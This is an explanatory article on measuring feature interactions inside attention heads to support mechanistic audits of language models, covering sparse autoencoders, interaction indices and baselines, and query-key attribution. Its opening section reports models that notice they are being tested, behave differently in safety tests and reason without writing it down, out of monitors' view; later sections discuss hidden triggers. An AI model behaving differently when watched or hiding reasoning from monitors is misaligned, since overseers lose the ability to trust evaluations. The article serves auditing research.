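# Measuring feature interactions inside attention to audit language models

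## Attention scores, features and interactions

Attention is the part of a language model that moves information from one place in a text to another. The model splits its input into tokens, which are words or pieces of words. At each token, small components called attention heads select which tokens in the text so far to read from. A head selects by comparing properties of the current token with properties of each candidate. For example, at a word that calls for a name, a head might select an earlier name. Neither token's property accounts for the selection by itself, so an explanation of the selection has to describe how the properties interact. Measuring these interactions is part of mechanistic interpretability, the study of the computations inside neural networks, and draws on older statistical work on joint effects that differ from the sum of separate effects.

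### Why auditors look inside a model

In a mechanistic audit, an examiner searches a model's internals for behaviour that its developers did not want, or for evidence that such behaviour is absent. The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government research body, treats auditing as one part of oversight. Its *Will it become harder to oversee AI systems?* distinguishes audits, which check a model for worrying tendencies before release, from monitoring during use and investigating incidents afterwards.

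A behavioural audit, the simplest kind, puts the model in a situation and records what it does. The result is good evidence only if the model would act the same way outside the test, and models now often suspect that they are being tested. In December 2026, AISI's *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* reported that several properties that monitoring depends on are weakening. According to a Chinese news report on that work, 凤凰网's *AI学会“心算”还能躲监控？* (2026), Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5.2 considered whether it was being evaluated in 96% of the rounds of one pre-release test. OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra solved mathematics problems that would take a strong student about 40 minutes, without writing out any working. The earlier models in the comparison managed only problems of about six minutes. A model that can do this much reasoning without writing it down can also leave more of its reasoning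 out of the text that a monitor reads.

A model that suspects it is being tested does not necessarily behave differently. *Eval-production behavior gaps in agent safety and the role of eval-awareness* (Hsu and Arnesen, 2026) compared six models in safety tests and in similar situations from real use, and all six did worse in the tests. Telling an agent that it was being evaluated made no significant difference, but telling it the right or wrong purpose of the test changed the results substantially, in opposite directions. The distortion therefore comes from what a model believes the test is about, and an auditor cannot assume that testing always makes a model look better.

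A model's internals provide a second line of evidence. For Mythos 5.2, Anthropic had an investigator with interpretability tools review the transcripts of its behavioural audit, and a judge then scored each transcript from 1 to 10. *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness* (cheema, 2026) reports that 43% of transcripts scored 6 or more, the level at which the internal readings link awareness of a test to a concrete choice. cheema objects that Anthropic gave little or no estimate of how much, or in which direction, that awareness changed the model's behaviour. Answering this objection would mean tracing an internal state into the computations that use it, many of which run through attention.

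### How a head computes a score

The standard description comes from *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits* (Elhage, Nanda and colleagues, 2021). Each token starts as a vector, its embedding, and every layer adds something to that vector. The running sum, called the residual stream, has hundreds of dimensions in small models and can have tens of thousands in large ones. Attention layers alternate with multilayer perceptrons (MLPs), which process each token separately, so only attention carries information between tokens. The heads in a layer work in parallel, and their outputs are added together.

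A head has three matrices that read from the residual stream. Multiplying a token's vector $x$ by $W_Q$ gives a query, by $W_K$ a key and by $W_V$ a value. The query and key determine where the head looks, and the value determines what it copies from there. For a query token $q$ and a key token $k$, the attention score is the dot product of query and key:

$$s = (W_Q x_q)^\top (W_K x_k) = x_q^\top W_{QK}\, x_k, \qquad W_{QK} = W_Q^\top W_K.$$

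Models usually divide the score by the square root of the head's dimension, a constant that $W_{QK}$ can absorb. The score is bilinear, meaning it is linear in each vector when the other is fixed. Doubling $x_q$ doubles the score, and if $x_q$ is a sum of two vectors, the score is the sum of the scores from each. Many models use rotary position embeddings, which make $W_{QK}$ depend on how far apart the two tokens are. For any one pair of tokens, the matrix is still constant, so the score is still bilinear.

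The softmax then turns the scores into attention weights, the shares of attention that the tokens receive:

$$a_k = \frac{e^{s_k}}{\sum_j e^{s_j}}.$$

The head adds up the value vectors using these weights, and a further matrix, $W_O$, writes the result back into the residual stream. Because the weights sum to one, each token's weight depends on the scores of all the others. A token with a score of 3 gets 79% of the attention when two other tokens score 1. If a fourth token scores 5, the first token's share falls to 12%. Adding an equal amount to every score leaves the weights unchanged. For this reason, Liu and Deng (2026), in *What Does a Sparse Autoencoder Feature Do?*, saw no contradiction in finding almost uniformly negative aggregate scores between features in Llama-3.1-8B, even though the model's attention works well. Explaining one score therefore only partly explains where the head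 attends. Kamath, Ameisen and colleagues (2025) also acknowledge this limit for their own method in *Tracing Attention Computation Through Feature Interactions*.

### Features and reconstruction error

Lee, Belinkov and colleagues (2026) point out in *Decomposing Query-Key Feature Interactions Using Contrastive Covariances* that an attention score, being a single number, doesn't show how the two tokens interact. Seeing more requires breaking the two vectors into meaningful pieces, usually features. A feature is a direction in the model's activations that represents some property of the text, and its activation at a particular token measures how strong that property is there.

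Models appear to represent more features than they have dimensions, so the directions overlap and nobody can read them off one coordinate at a time. A common tool for finding them is the sparse autoencoder, a small network that learns to rebuild a model's activations from a few ingredients. In the notation of *Discovering Millions of Interpretable Features with Sparse Autoencoders* (2026), the encoder computes feature activations

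$$f(x) = \sigma(W_{\text{enc}}\,x + b_{\text{enc}}),$$

where $\sigma$ is a nonlinear function such as one that sets negative numbers to zero. The decoder multiplies each activation by that feature's direction and adds the results, plus a constant bias vector. Training rewards accurate reconstruction and penalises the use of many features at once. The full set of learned directions for one place in the model is a dictionary.

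The features have no labels. Researchers usually infer a feature's meaning from the texts on which it is most active, and often have another language model write the description. Liu and Deng prefer to infer the meaning from the weights. For one feature in Gemma-2-9B, the output tokens that its direction promotes most include "freezer", "refrigeration" and "ice".

A dictionary never rebuilds the activations perfectly, and the difference is the reconstruction error. One way to gauge it is to run the model on the reconstructions instead of the real activations and see how much worse it predicts text. *Massive Activations Confound Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) reports this for nine models as a rise in cross-entropy, the average negative log probability of the true next token. With standard autoencoders, the rise was 0.089 nats for Llama-3.1-8B, from a baseline of 2.725, and 0.238 nats for Pythia-6.9B,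 the largest of the nine. The typical (geometric mean) probability on the correct token therefore fell by about 9% and 21%, respectively. These figures measure the effect on the model's overall predictions, and a given attention score may be affected more or less. Kamath and colleagues traced how Claude 3.5 Haiku picks an option in a multiple-choice question, but they could not fully work out how its "correct answer" features arise because reconstruction errors obscured the inputs from other tokens.

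The choice of features depends partly on human judgment. Lee and colleagues trained single attention heads on an artificial task with two known hidden variables, each with several components. When a head had enough dimensions, it handled the components independently, although the researchers had defined each variable as one unit. Every measurement of interactions depends on such choices, because a different dictionary would divide the same attention score into different terms.

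### Two meanings of "interaction"

Write the query token's vector as features plus a remainder, $x_q = \sum_i z_i d_i + r_q$, where $d_i$ is the direction of feature $i$, $z_i$ is its activation and $r_q$ holds the decoder's bias and the reconstruction error. Write the key token's vector in the same way, $x_k = \sum_j y_j d_j + r_k$. Bilinearity lets us multiply out the score:

$$s = \sum_{i,j} z_i\, y_j\, c_{ij} \;+\; \sum_i z_i\, d_i^\top W_{QK}\, r_k \;+\; \sum_j y_j\, r_q^\top W_{QK}\, d_j \;+\; r_q^\top W_{QK}\, r_k,$$

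with $c_{ij} = d_i^\top W_{QK}\, d_j$. The coupling $c_{ij}$ depends only on the head's weights and the dictionary. It gives the strength with which feature $i$ on the query side and feature $j$ on the key side raise or lower the score. The product $z_i y_j c_{ij}$ is their query-key term, the contribution of the pair on this particular input. In interpretability work, "interaction" often means such a term. Kamath and colleagues, for example, found heads in Claude 3.5 Haiku where a "yellow" feature on the query side and "banana" features on the key side together raised the score, while "red" with "banana" lowered it.

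Statisticians mean something else by the word. They remove parts of an input, watch the output and ask whether the effects add up. The rule that gives the output for each choice of which parts to keep is a set function, $F$, and whatever takes the place of a removed part is the baseline. The interaction of a group of parts is what remains of their joint effect after subtracting the effects of all smaller groups inside it. For a pair that is

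$$I(i,j) = F(\{i,j\}) - F(\{i\}) - F(\{j\}) + F(\varnothing).$$

The order of an interaction is the number of parts in the group, so a pair has order two. This definition applies to any output of any model and does not involve dot products.

For attention scores the two meanings coincide under certain conditions. Let the parts be the features of the two tokens, let the two tokens be different, and remove a feature by setting its activation to zero. Leave everything else as it was, including the remainders $r_q$ and $r_k$. If $a_i$ and $b_j$ are switches equal to 1 for a feature that stays and 0 for one that goes, the expansion above becomes

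$$F = C + \sum_i a_i A_i + \sum_j b_j B_j + \sum_{i,j} a_i b_j\, z_i y_j c_{ij},$$

where $C$, $A_i$ and $B_j$ are fixed numbers that come from the terms with a remainder in them. Now substitute. With both features of a pair off, the score is $C$. With one on, it is $C + A_i$ or $C + B_j$. With both on, it is $C + A_i + B_j + z_i y_j c_{ij}$. Everything except the last piece cancels in the formula for $I(i,j)$, and the interaction equals the query-key term.

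To illustrate the cancellation with invented numbers, suppose "yellow" has activation 2 on the query side, "banana" has activation 3 on the key side, and their coupling is 0.5. Their term is then $2 \times 3 \times 0.5 = 3$. Let $C = 0.2$, $A = 1$ and $B = -0.5$.

| Features present | Score |
| --- | --- |
| neither | 0.2 |
| "yellow" only | 1.2 |
| "banana" only | −0.3 |
| both | 3.7 |

The interaction is 3.7 − 1.2 + 0.3 + 0.2 = 3.0. A second key feature, for nouns in general, has an effect of 0.4 by itself and an interaction of −2 with "yellow". With all three features present, the score is 2.1. This equals the sum of the constant, the three single effects and the two pairwise interactions, so the three-way interaction is zero.

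No product of three or more switches occurs in $F$, so every interaction of order three or more in the score is exactly zero. Two features on the same side also have no interaction. The interaction of a pair doesn't depend on which other features are present, so interaction indices that average it over contexts all give the same value.

Removing only query feature $i$ from an intact input lowers the score by $A_i + \sum_j z_i y_j c_{ij}$. Because this total includes the feature's interactions with all its partners, it does not determine the separate terms.

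The conditions matter, though some are stricter than others:

- **Baseline.** If an average activation replaces a removed feature, each activation in the pair's interaction gives way to its distance from the average. The value changes, but the higher orders stay at zero.
- **Distinct tokens.** A head can also attend from a token to itself. One switch then acts on both sides, and the interaction of two features becomes $z_i z_j (c_{ij} + c_{ji})$. Again nothing appears above order two.
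- **Normalisation.** Before a head reads the residual stream, most models rescale each token's vector by a measure of its size, which depends on every feature present. If the rescaling responds to each removal, features on the same side begin to interact and higher orders appear. Kamath and colleagues avoid this by replacing the normalisation with a linear approximation first. Liu and Deng normalise each feature's direction separately, which departs from what the model does on a real input.
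- **Place of removal.** The derivation covers changes to the vectors that the head reads. A feature removed several layers earlier passes through nonlinear steps on the way, and the result no longer holds.

### What can be listed and what needs estimating

The pairwise feature interactions in an attention score can be computed directly. Each is the product of the two features' activations, which come from one run of the model, and their coupling, which comes from the weights. Listing them all is difficult because a dictionary of 16,384 features has about 268 million ordered pairs per head, but on a given input only the pairs in which both features are active contribute.

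These couplings are far from independent, because the rank of $W_{QK}$ cannot exceed the dimension of the queries and keys, which is often just 64 or 128. In an artificial task from Lee and colleagues, when the two hidden variables needed more dimensions than the head had, the head compressed them, and components of one variable acquired couplings with components of the other. An auditor can therefore compute a coupling exactly even when it is only a side effect of limited dimensions and does not reflect a useful match between the two properties.

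The shortcut doesn't work beyond the attention score. The softmax makes each attention weight depend on the scores of all the competing tokens, and later layers add more nonlinear steps, so interactions of any order can arise in the weights or in the model's final answer. To measure these interactions, an auditor has to remove features and run the model again. Each choice of which features to keep and which to remove is called a mask, and each mask requires at least one run. With twenty features, there are 1,048,576 possible masks.

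## Choosing an interaction measure and a baseline

Within a single attention score, the choice of interaction index hardly matters, because all indices that average over contexts give the same value. After the softmax, these indices differ, sometimes even on whether two features interact. An auditor who studies attention weights or the model's final answer therefore has to choose an index and a baseline.

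### Discrete derivatives and Möbius coefficients

The formula for $I(i,j)$ in the previous section compares four masks, all with every other part absent. The same comparison works when some set $T$ of other parts stays in place:

$$\Delta_{ij}F(T) = F(T\cup\{i,j\}) - F(T\cup\{i\}) - F(T\cup\{j\}) + F(T).$$

This is the discrete derivative for the pair in the context $T$. It measures how much the presence of $i$ changes the effect of adding $j$. Tsai, Yeh and Ravikumar (2022), in *Faith-Shap*, give the general form for a group $S$ of any size:

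$$\Delta_S F(T) = \sum_{L\subseteq S} (-1)^{|S|-|L|}\, F(T\cup L).$$

With an empty context, the result is the group's Möbius coefficient, $m(S) = \Delta_S F(\varnothing)$, also known as the Harsanyi dividend. For a pair, this is the $I(i,j)$ of the previous section. Möbius coefficients lose no information, because summing the coefficients of all groups inside a set gives back the output for that set. However, $n$ parts have $2^n$ coefficients, and each one describes a group with everything else removed, such as two words with the rest of the prompt deleted.

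### Indices that average over contexts

Several indices replace the empty context with an average. Thies, Baniecki and colleagues (2026), in *Proxy-Based Approximation of Shapley and Banzhaf Interactions*, write them as one family,

$$\phi_S = \sum_{T\subseteq N\setminus S} p_{|T|}\,\Delta_S F(T),$$

where $N$ is the set of all parts and the weights $p$ depend only on the sizes of the sets. The Shapley interaction index gives each context size the same total weight, so nearly empty and nearly full contexts count as much as half-full ones. The Banzhaf interaction index gives each individual context the same weight, as if a coin toss decided whether to keep each other part. With many parts, almost all of that weight falls on contexts that are about half full.

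The Shapley interaction index extends the Shapley value, a rule from game theory for dividing a total among individual players. Four axioms uniquely determine the Shapley value. The values must be linear in $F$, be equal for parts that behave identically, be zero for a part that never matters, and add up to $F(N)-F(\varnothing)$. Tsai and colleagues point out that these axioms no longer determine a unique rule when groups also receive values. The Shapley interaction index gives up the last axiom, because its values for single parts already add up to the total before the values for pairs are included.

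Shapley-Taylor scores sum to a fixed total. The user sets a maximum order $\ell$. Groups smaller than $\ell$ get their Möbius coefficients, and groups of size $\ell$ also share all higher-order effects. Tsai and colleagues use an example of eleven workers to show how this can mislead. A task needs at least two people, each person adds one unit, and each pair loses $p$ units to friction. With $p = 0.1$ and $\ell = 2$, Shapley-Taylor gives each worker zero, because one person alone produces nothing. It then divides the whole output of 5.5 units among the 55 pairs, at +0.1 each, as if the workers helped one another.

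Faith-Shap, the index that Tsai and colleagues propose, avoids this by fitting a function to all the masks at once. It chooses values $E_T$ for all groups of up to $\ell$ parts to minimise

$$\sum_{S} \mu(S)\Big(F(S) - \sum_{T\subseteq S,\,|T|\le \ell} E_T\Big)^2, \qquad \mu(S)\propto \frac{n-1}{\binom{n}{|S|}\,|S|\,(n-|S|)},$$

with an exact match required for the empty and the full set. For the eleven workers, it gives 0.95 per person and −0.091 per pair, close to the one unit and the 0.1 of friction in the set-up. The cap still has a cost. Enouen and Liu (2025), in *INSTASHAP*, prove that Faith-Shap up to order $k$ is a fully reliable account only of functions with no interactions above order $k$.

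The Fourier coefficient measures how closely the output follows the parity of the group, meaning whether the number of its parts that remain is odd or even:

$$\hat F(S) = \frac{1}{2^n}\sum_{T\subseteq N} (-1)^{|S\cap T|}\,F(T).$$

*SPEX* (Kang, Butler and colleagues, 2025) uses Fourier coefficients because converting the model's outputs to them does not amplify noise, whereas converting to Möbius coefficients does. It also derives formulas that turn Fourier coefficients into the other indices. For instance, the Banzhaf interaction is $(-2)^{|S|}\hat F(S)$. The conversion table in *ProxySPEX* (Butler, Agarwal and colleagues, 2025) gives $-2\hat F(S)$ for all orders, which is correct only for single parts.

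All these measures are weighted sums of Möbius coefficients. In the table, $s$ and $t$ are the sizes of $S$ and $T$, and the sums run over every group $T$ that contains $S$, including $S$ itself.

| Measure | Formula | What it measures |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Möbius | $m(S)$ | The group's own effect with all else removed |
| Shapley interaction | $\sum_T m(T)/(t-s+1)$ | Average effect, with all context sizes equal |
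| Banzhaf interaction | $\sum_T 2^{s-t}\,m(T)$ | Average effect, with all contexts equal |
| Shapley-Taylor | $m(S)$ if $s<\ell$; $\sum_T m(T)/\binom{t}{\ell}$ if $s=\ell$ | The group's share of the total output |
| Faith-Shap, for $s=\ell$ | $m(S)+\tfrac12\sum_{t>\ell} m(T)\binom{t-1}{\ell}/\binom{t+\ell-1}{2\ell}$ | The group's term in the best fit up to order $\ell$ |
| Fourier | $(-1)^s\sum_T 2^{-t}\,m(T)$ | Dependence on the group's parity |

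For groups smaller than $\ell$, Faith-Shap adds a different correction to the Möbius coefficient:

$$E_S = m(S) + (-1)^{\ell-s}\sum_{t>\ell} w_t\,M_t, \qquad w_t = \binom{\ell}{s}\binom{t-1}{\ell}\,\frac{s}{\ell+s}\Big/\binom{t+\ell-1}{t-s-1},$$

where $M_t$ is the sum of the Möbius coefficients of all groups of $t$ parts that contain $S$.

### Statistics that average over a dataset

An older line of statistical work asks whether two variables interact in a model generally, across a whole dataset. Friedman and Popescu (2008), in *Predictive learning via rule ensembles*, built their H-statistic from partial dependence functions. The partial dependence $P_{jk}$ is the model's average prediction when variables $j$ and $k$ have given values and the others vary as they do in the data. After shifting each function to have mean zero, they compute

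$$H^2_{jk} = \frac{\sum_x \big[P_{jk}(x_j,x_k) - P_j(x_j) - P_k(x_k)\big]^2}{\sum_x P_{jk}(x_j,x_k)^2},$$

with both sums running over the data. The result is the share of variation in the pair's joint effect that the two separate effects leave unexplained. A model fitted to finite data can give a positive value by chance. As *Fitting Prediction Rule Ensembles with R Package pre* (2017) describes, Friedman and Popescu therefore compare the statistic with its values for models fitted to artificial data that contain no interactions.

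Functional ANOVA (analysis of variance) splits a model into a constant, a function of each variable, a function of each pair, and so on. At a given input, the value of each component is a Möbius coefficient with an average over the data as the baseline. If the variables are independent, the variances of the components add up to the variance of the model's output. These variances, called Sobol indices, show how much each group of variables matters across the dataset. Enouen and Liu note that this sum no longer holds when variables are correlated. The usual replacement, a covariance, can be negative and mixes real joint effects with information that the variables share.

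The H-statistic and Sobol indices average over inputs, so neither explains the output for one particular input. Averaging also hides rare behaviour, which auditors are often looking for. If a hidden trigger raises an output from 0 to 1 on one input in 10,000, it adds only about 0.0001 to the output's variance.

### What replaces a removed part

Enouen and Liu distinguish three kinds of baseline:

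- **A fixed value.** Butler and colleagues set the outputs of removed attention heads to zero. Kang and colleagues replace removed words with a special token. When they hide "never" in "Her acting never fails to impress", a sentiment classifier's score changes from positive to negative.
- **Random draws from the data, independent of the parts that stay.** The set function is then the model's average output over many draws.
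- **Random draws that fit the parts that stay.** If "New" stays and the next word goes, the draws will often contain "York".

*Tractable Shapley Values and Interactions via Tensor Networks* (Heidari, Li and Rabusseau, 2026) calls independent draws interventional and fitting draws observational. The two can give different answers about which features the model uses. Suppose two features always occur together, in half of all inputs, and the output equals the second feature. Take an input where both are present. With independent draws, the average output is 1/2 when the second feature is removed and 1 when it is kept, whether or not the first is removed, so the interaction is zero. With fitting draws, if only the first feature is kept, the second is always drawn as present. The average output is then 1/2 with both removed and 1 in the other three cases, so the interaction is $1-1-1+1/2=-1/2$,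 even though the model ignores the first feature.

Independent draws and fixed values therefore suit a mechanistic audit better, because the auditor wants to know what the model computes, not what its inputs have in common. But they can create combinations that never occur in use, and Enouen and Liu prefer fitting draws for this reason. Aghilar, Fidanza and colleagues (2026), in *The Representational Limit of Scalar Interactions*, reply that behaviour on unusual combinations is part of what an intervention is meant to measure. That settles what the number means, but an auditor still has to ask whether a strong interaction on an impossible input would matter in practice.

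### How a three-way XOR can disappear

Three-way XOR outputs 1 if an odd number of its three binary inputs are 1, and 0 otherwise. On the input (1, 1, 1) the output is 1.

With a zero baseline, removing an input sets it to 0. The output is 0 for the empty set, 1 for each single input, 0 for each pair and 1 for all three. The Möbius coefficients are then 1 for each single input, $0-1-1+0=-2$ for each pair, and $1-3\times0+3\times1-0=4$ for the triple.

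With a uniform random baseline, each removed input becomes 0 or 1 with equal probability. One missing input is enough to make the parity a coin toss, so the average output is 1/2 for every set except the full one, where it is 1. The single inputs and the pairs get zero, and the triple gets 1/2. Putting these coefficients into the formulas gives the following values for a pair:

| Measure for one pair | Zero baseline | Random baseline |
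| --- | --- | --- |
| Möbius | −2 | 0 |
| Shapley or Banzhaf interaction | 0 | 1/4 |
| Shapley-Taylor, maximum order 2 | −2/3 | 1/6 |
| Faith-Shap, maximum order 2 | 0 | 1/4 |
| Fourier | 0 | 1/16 |

Each column has a zero where the other has a clear effect. With the zero baseline, the discrete derivative of a pair is −2 when the third input is absent and +2 when it is present, so the Shapley and Banzhaf averages are zero. With the random baseline, the two values are 0 and 1/2. The Möbius coefficient uses only the context without the third input, so it is 0, while the averages are 1/4.

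XOR is an extreme case, and a hidden trigger is more likely to be a conjunction, which outputs 1 only if all three features are present. With a zero baseline, the triple then has a Möbius coefficient of 1 and every smaller group has a coefficient of zero. A search that stops at pairs would therefore find no Möbius interaction. With a uniform random baseline, the output is 1/8, 1/4, 1/2 or 1 as the number of features kept rises from zero to three, and every single feature, every pair and the triple has a coefficient of 1/8. If the replacement values come from another prompt that also contains the trigger, the output is always 1 and every interaction is zero.

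### Unique, redundant and synergistic effects

Aghilar and colleagues argue that one signed number per pair cannot distinguish synergy, where parts achieve more together than separately, from redundancy, where they do the same job, although positive interactions are commonly read as synergy and negative ones as redundancy. Their theorem concerns the three-way XOR with a uniform random baseline, where no pair has an effect without the third input. The Shapley interaction index still gives each pair 1/4 or −1/4, depending on the input. According to the theorem, Shapley-Taylor and Faith-Shap give each pair zero, but this is true only if the maximum order is at least three. With a maximum order of two, Shapley-Taylor gives each pair 1/6 and Faith-Shap gives 1/4 on (1, 1, 1), as in the table.

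As an alternative, Aghilar and colleagues measure how much each feature improves the model's accuracy. Let $L(C)$ be the average loss, or prediction error, when the model keeps only the features in $C$. The gain from adding feature $i$ is

$$g_i(C) = L(C) - L(C\cup\{i\}).$$

They summarise the gains over all contexts $C$ with three numbers:

$$U_i = \min_C g_i(C), \qquad R_i = g_i(\varnothing) - U_i, \qquad S_i = \max_C g_i(C) - g_i(\varnothing).$$

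The unique part $U_i$ is the smallest gain from adding feature $i$ in any context. The redundant part $R_i$ is the gain from the feature alone minus this smallest gain, and the synergistic part $S_i$ is the largest gain in any context minus the gain from the feature alone. The three parts therefore add up to the largest gain. For pairs of features, the method records the largest positive and largest negative discrete derivatives of accuracy separately, so they can't cancel.

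In the XOR example with random replacement and squared error, the loss is 1/2 until all three inputs are present, then falls to zero. Each input gets $(U,R,S)=(0,0,1/2)$, which is pure synergy. But each input of a two-way XOR gets the same profile, so we can't tell the group's size or members from it. The profile also depends on the baseline. If we replace missing inputs with zeros instead, an input of the three-way XOR has a gain of 1 when no other input is present, −1 when one other is present, and 1 when both are. Its profile becomes $(-1,2,0)$, which has no synergy.

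Aghilar and colleagues state several limits. The theorem describes an exact failure on functions whose interactions all have order three or more, and they do not present it as an impossibility result for all functions. A full list of Möbius coefficients would also reveal the XOR, at order three, so the example is evidence against stopping at pairs as much as against using single numbers. The profile also needs up to $2^n$ contexts. If the auditor tests only some of them, the smallest gain found may be too high, which overstates uniqueness. By the same reasoning, the largest gain found may be too low, which understates synergy and can miss a hidden conjunction.

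They also tested the method on small networks trained on artificial data in which the features' roles were known. The estimates correlated strongly with the true roles for uniqueness (0.98) and synergy between pairs (0.91). For redundancy, the correlations were only 0.19 for single features and 0.26 for pairs, so a low redundancy score is weak evidence that a feature has no substitute. Switching from uniform random replacements to values drawn from the data changed the redundancy and synergy scores by about 0.1 on average, and by almost 0.2 on the one dataset with continuous features. Aghilar and colleagues advise justifying the baseline, comparing several plausible ones and reporting how much the results change.

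### Which measure for which audit question

The query-key terms are enough to explain why a head gave one token a high attention score. Möbius coefficients are the most direct choice for studying a suspected trigger in one prompt, provided the baseline comes from a similar prompt without the trigger and the search includes groups of features as large as the suspected conjunction.

An auditor may instead want to know what would happen if developers disabled two components of a working model. The discrete derivative with every other component in place, $\Delta_{ij}F(N\setminus\{i,j\})$, gives this exactly and takes only four masks. None of the averages does, because most of the contexts they include are far from the intact model. If the auditor is worried that another component would take over after one is disabled, the unique and redundant parts are a better guide than a signed average, despite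 the weak results for redundancy. Aghilar and colleagues apply them to attention heads in GPT-2 for a similar reason.

Banzhaf interactions and Fourier coefficients suit broad searches for feature combinations that matter under many random masks. Faith-Shap is useful when the auditor needs a short formula that predicts the model's output, and its errors on fresh masks show whether the chosen maximum order was too low. Shapley-Taylor suits a report whose values must add up to the output, but the signs of its highest-order values are unsafe to interpret. The H-statistic and Sobol indices describe a model's typical behaviour across a dataset, and a low value gives almost no information about rare triggers.

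## Listing the query-key terms behind an attention score

An auditor can compute the query-key terms behind an attention score directly, without masks or an interaction index. Ge, Zhu and colleagues (2024) did this for GPT-2 Small in *Automatically Identifying Local and Global Circuits with Linear Computation Graphs*, using a text in which "WebM" occurs twice. At the second "Web", one head attended to the first "M". The largest terms behind that score paired a query-side feature for "Web" with a key-side feature for tokens that follow "Web". Kamath and colleagues applied the same idea, which they call query-key (QK) attribution, to Claude 3.5 Haiku and added a way to find the heads worth explaining.

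### From two token vectors to a ranked list

The method starts with a sparse autoencoder for the residual stream at each layer. The autoencoder for the layer a head reads from splits each token's vector into features and a remainder. Kamath and colleagues divide the remainder into the decoder bias $b$, which is the same for every token, and the reconstruction error, which varies by token. Multiplying out the score then gives nine groups of terms, because each of the three kinds of component on the query side is multiplied with each of the three on the key side. Liu and Deng expand the score using features and biases only, which gives the score for the reconstructed tokens. This can differ from the model's actual score.

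Kamath and colleagues then sort the terms by magnitude and show the descriptions of the two features side by side. For example, suppose a query token has two active features, "Mary" with activation 2 and "name of an aunt or uncle" with activation 1. The key token also has two, "token after Mary" with activation 1.5 and "name of an aunt or uncle" with activation 2. With invented couplings of 1.0, 0.1, 0 and 0.8, the terms are:

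| Query feature | Key: "token after Mary" (1.5) | Key: "name of an aunt or uncle" (2) |
| --- | --- | --- |
| "Mary" (2) | 2 × 1.5 × 1.0 = 3.0 | 2 × 2 × 0.1 = 0.4 |
| "name of an aunt or uncle" (1) | 1 × 1.5 × 0 = 0 | 1 × 2 × 0.8 = 1.6 |

The sum is 5.0, and the two largest terms account for 4.6 of it. The most active features do not always produce the largest term. "Mary" and the key feature for aunts and uncles have the largest product of activations, 4, but their coupling is weak, so their term is only 0.4.

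If the head's real score is 6.5, the remaining 1.5 comes from terms that contain a bias or an error. These terms need listing too, because they could be large and partly cancel, as +4 and −2.5 would.

A term that pairs a query-side bias with a key-side feature makes the head favour tokens with that feature, whatever the current token is. Ge and colleagues found a head in GPT-2 Small that attends to square brackets in this way. A key-side bias matters less. Without normalisation or rotary position embeddings, it adds the same amount to every candidate token's score. The softmax cancels equal additions, so such a term can top the list without affecting which token the head attends to.

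Real lists are much longer than the example. *Circuit Tracing* (Ameisen, Lindsey et al., 2025) reports on the order of a hundred active features per token for a related kind of dictionary. At that density, one pair of tokens has about 10,000 feature pairs in each head.

### Normalisation and rotary position embeddings

For models with normalisation, an auditor can keep the expansion exact by fixing each vector's divisor at its value in the actual run. If the divisor is 2 on the query side and 1 on the key side, every term in the example halves and the ranking stays the same. Kamath and colleagues also fold any bias in the normalisation layer into $b$. The list describes the actual run and does not exactly predict the score after removing "Mary", because the removal would change the divisor.

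Rotary position embeddings rotate the query and the key by angles that depend on their positions. The coupling then becomes

$$c_{ij}(\Delta) = d_i^\top W_Q^\top R_\Delta W_K\, d_j,$$

where $R_\Delta$ is the rotation for two tokens that are $\Delta$ positions apart. The same two features can therefore attract at one distance and repel at another, and an auditor must recompute the coupling for each distance.

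Franco, Rohr and colleagues (2026), in *Finding Interpretable Prompt-Specific Circuits in Language Models*, move the rotation into the token vectors instead. If $W_K$ has full rank, then for every vector $x$ there is a vector $x'$ with $W_K x' = R\,W_K x$, and the same holds for queries. Each head then has one fixed matrix for all distances, which makes its structure easier to study, but the dependence on position moves to the features, whose directions now change with the token's place in the text.

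### Finding the heads that matter

A ranked list shows why a head attended to a token, but not whether that attention affected the answer. Kamath and colleagues link the attention to the answer using attribution graphs, which Ameisen and colleagues had introduced four months earlier. The nodes of a graph are mainly the features active on one prompt, and an edge gives the direct effect of one feature on another. To make these effects linear, Ameisen and colleagues kept attention weights fixed at their observed values. Their graphs could therefore show that information moved from one token to another, but not why. When Haiku completed a sentence with the name "Sally", the graph traced the answer to an earlier "Sally" but did not show why the model attended to that token.

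Head loadings divide an edge among the heads that carry it. For a source feature $s$ and a target feature $t$ one layer later, head $h$ has the loading

$$z_s\, z_t\,\big(d_t^\top W_O^h W_V^h\, d_s\big)\, a^h,$$

where $z_s$ and $z_t$ are the activations and $a^h$ is the attention weight from the target's token to the source's token. The factor in brackets measures how strongly the head turns the source direction into the target direction when it copies. Suppose the activations multiply to 3. A head with an attention weight of 0.9 and a conversion factor of 0.01 has a loading of 0.027. A head with a weight of only 0.3 and a factor of 0.5 has a loading of 0.45, so its query-key terms are the ones to read.

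The formula requires the two features to be in adjacent layers. If several layers separate them, the information can pass through one of the heads at each layer or stay in the residual stream. With $H$ heads per layer and $L$ layers, there are $(H+1)^L$ routes. Sixteen heads and ten layers give about two trillion, not counting the different tokens a route can visit. Using features at every layer avoids this, because each edge crosses only one layer and has sixteen loadings. The long routes still exist as chains of short edges, but an auditor can discard the weak ones layer by layer.

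Kamath and colleagues considered three ways to put features at every layer, including sparse autoencoders on the output of each attention layer. They chose sparse autoencoders on the residual stream because the other two options accumulated more reconstruction error, until the errors dominated the graphs. However, this choice makes effects through the MLPs nonlinear, so an edge may hold only for the prompt under study.

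The third is the multitoken transcoder, which *Progress on Attention*, by Jermyn, Lindsey and colleagues, describes as a replacement for an attention layer. An encoder computes features at each source token. Each feature has its own fixed mixture of the original heads' attention patterns. This mixture carries the feature's activation to later tokens, where a decoder writes the output. In an 18-layer model with 100,000 such features, one feature attended to whatever was out of place, such as the few 2s in a list of 1s. When Jermyn and colleagues allowed each feature only one head, the transcoder usually needed two to four times as many active features for the same accuracy. This is evidence that models spread some attention behaviour across several heads. If so, the list for any single head explains only part of that behaviour. Multitoken transcoders take their attention patterns from the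 original model, so they show what information moves and where it goes, but not why the heads attend there.

### "Aunt Sally" and "Aunt Mary Sue"

Given "I always loved visiting Aunt Sally. Whenever I was feeling sad, Aunt", Haiku continues with "Sally". This is induction, the repetition of a pattern from earlier in the text. It involves two groups of attention heads. In the first group, the "Sally" token attends to the "Aunt" before it, and the main terms pair query features for first names with key features for titles that precede a name. These heads record on the "Sally" token that the previous token was "Aunt". In the second group, the second "Aunt" attends back to "Sally" through terms that combine a heuristic for finding any name with one for finding the name of an aunt or uncle.

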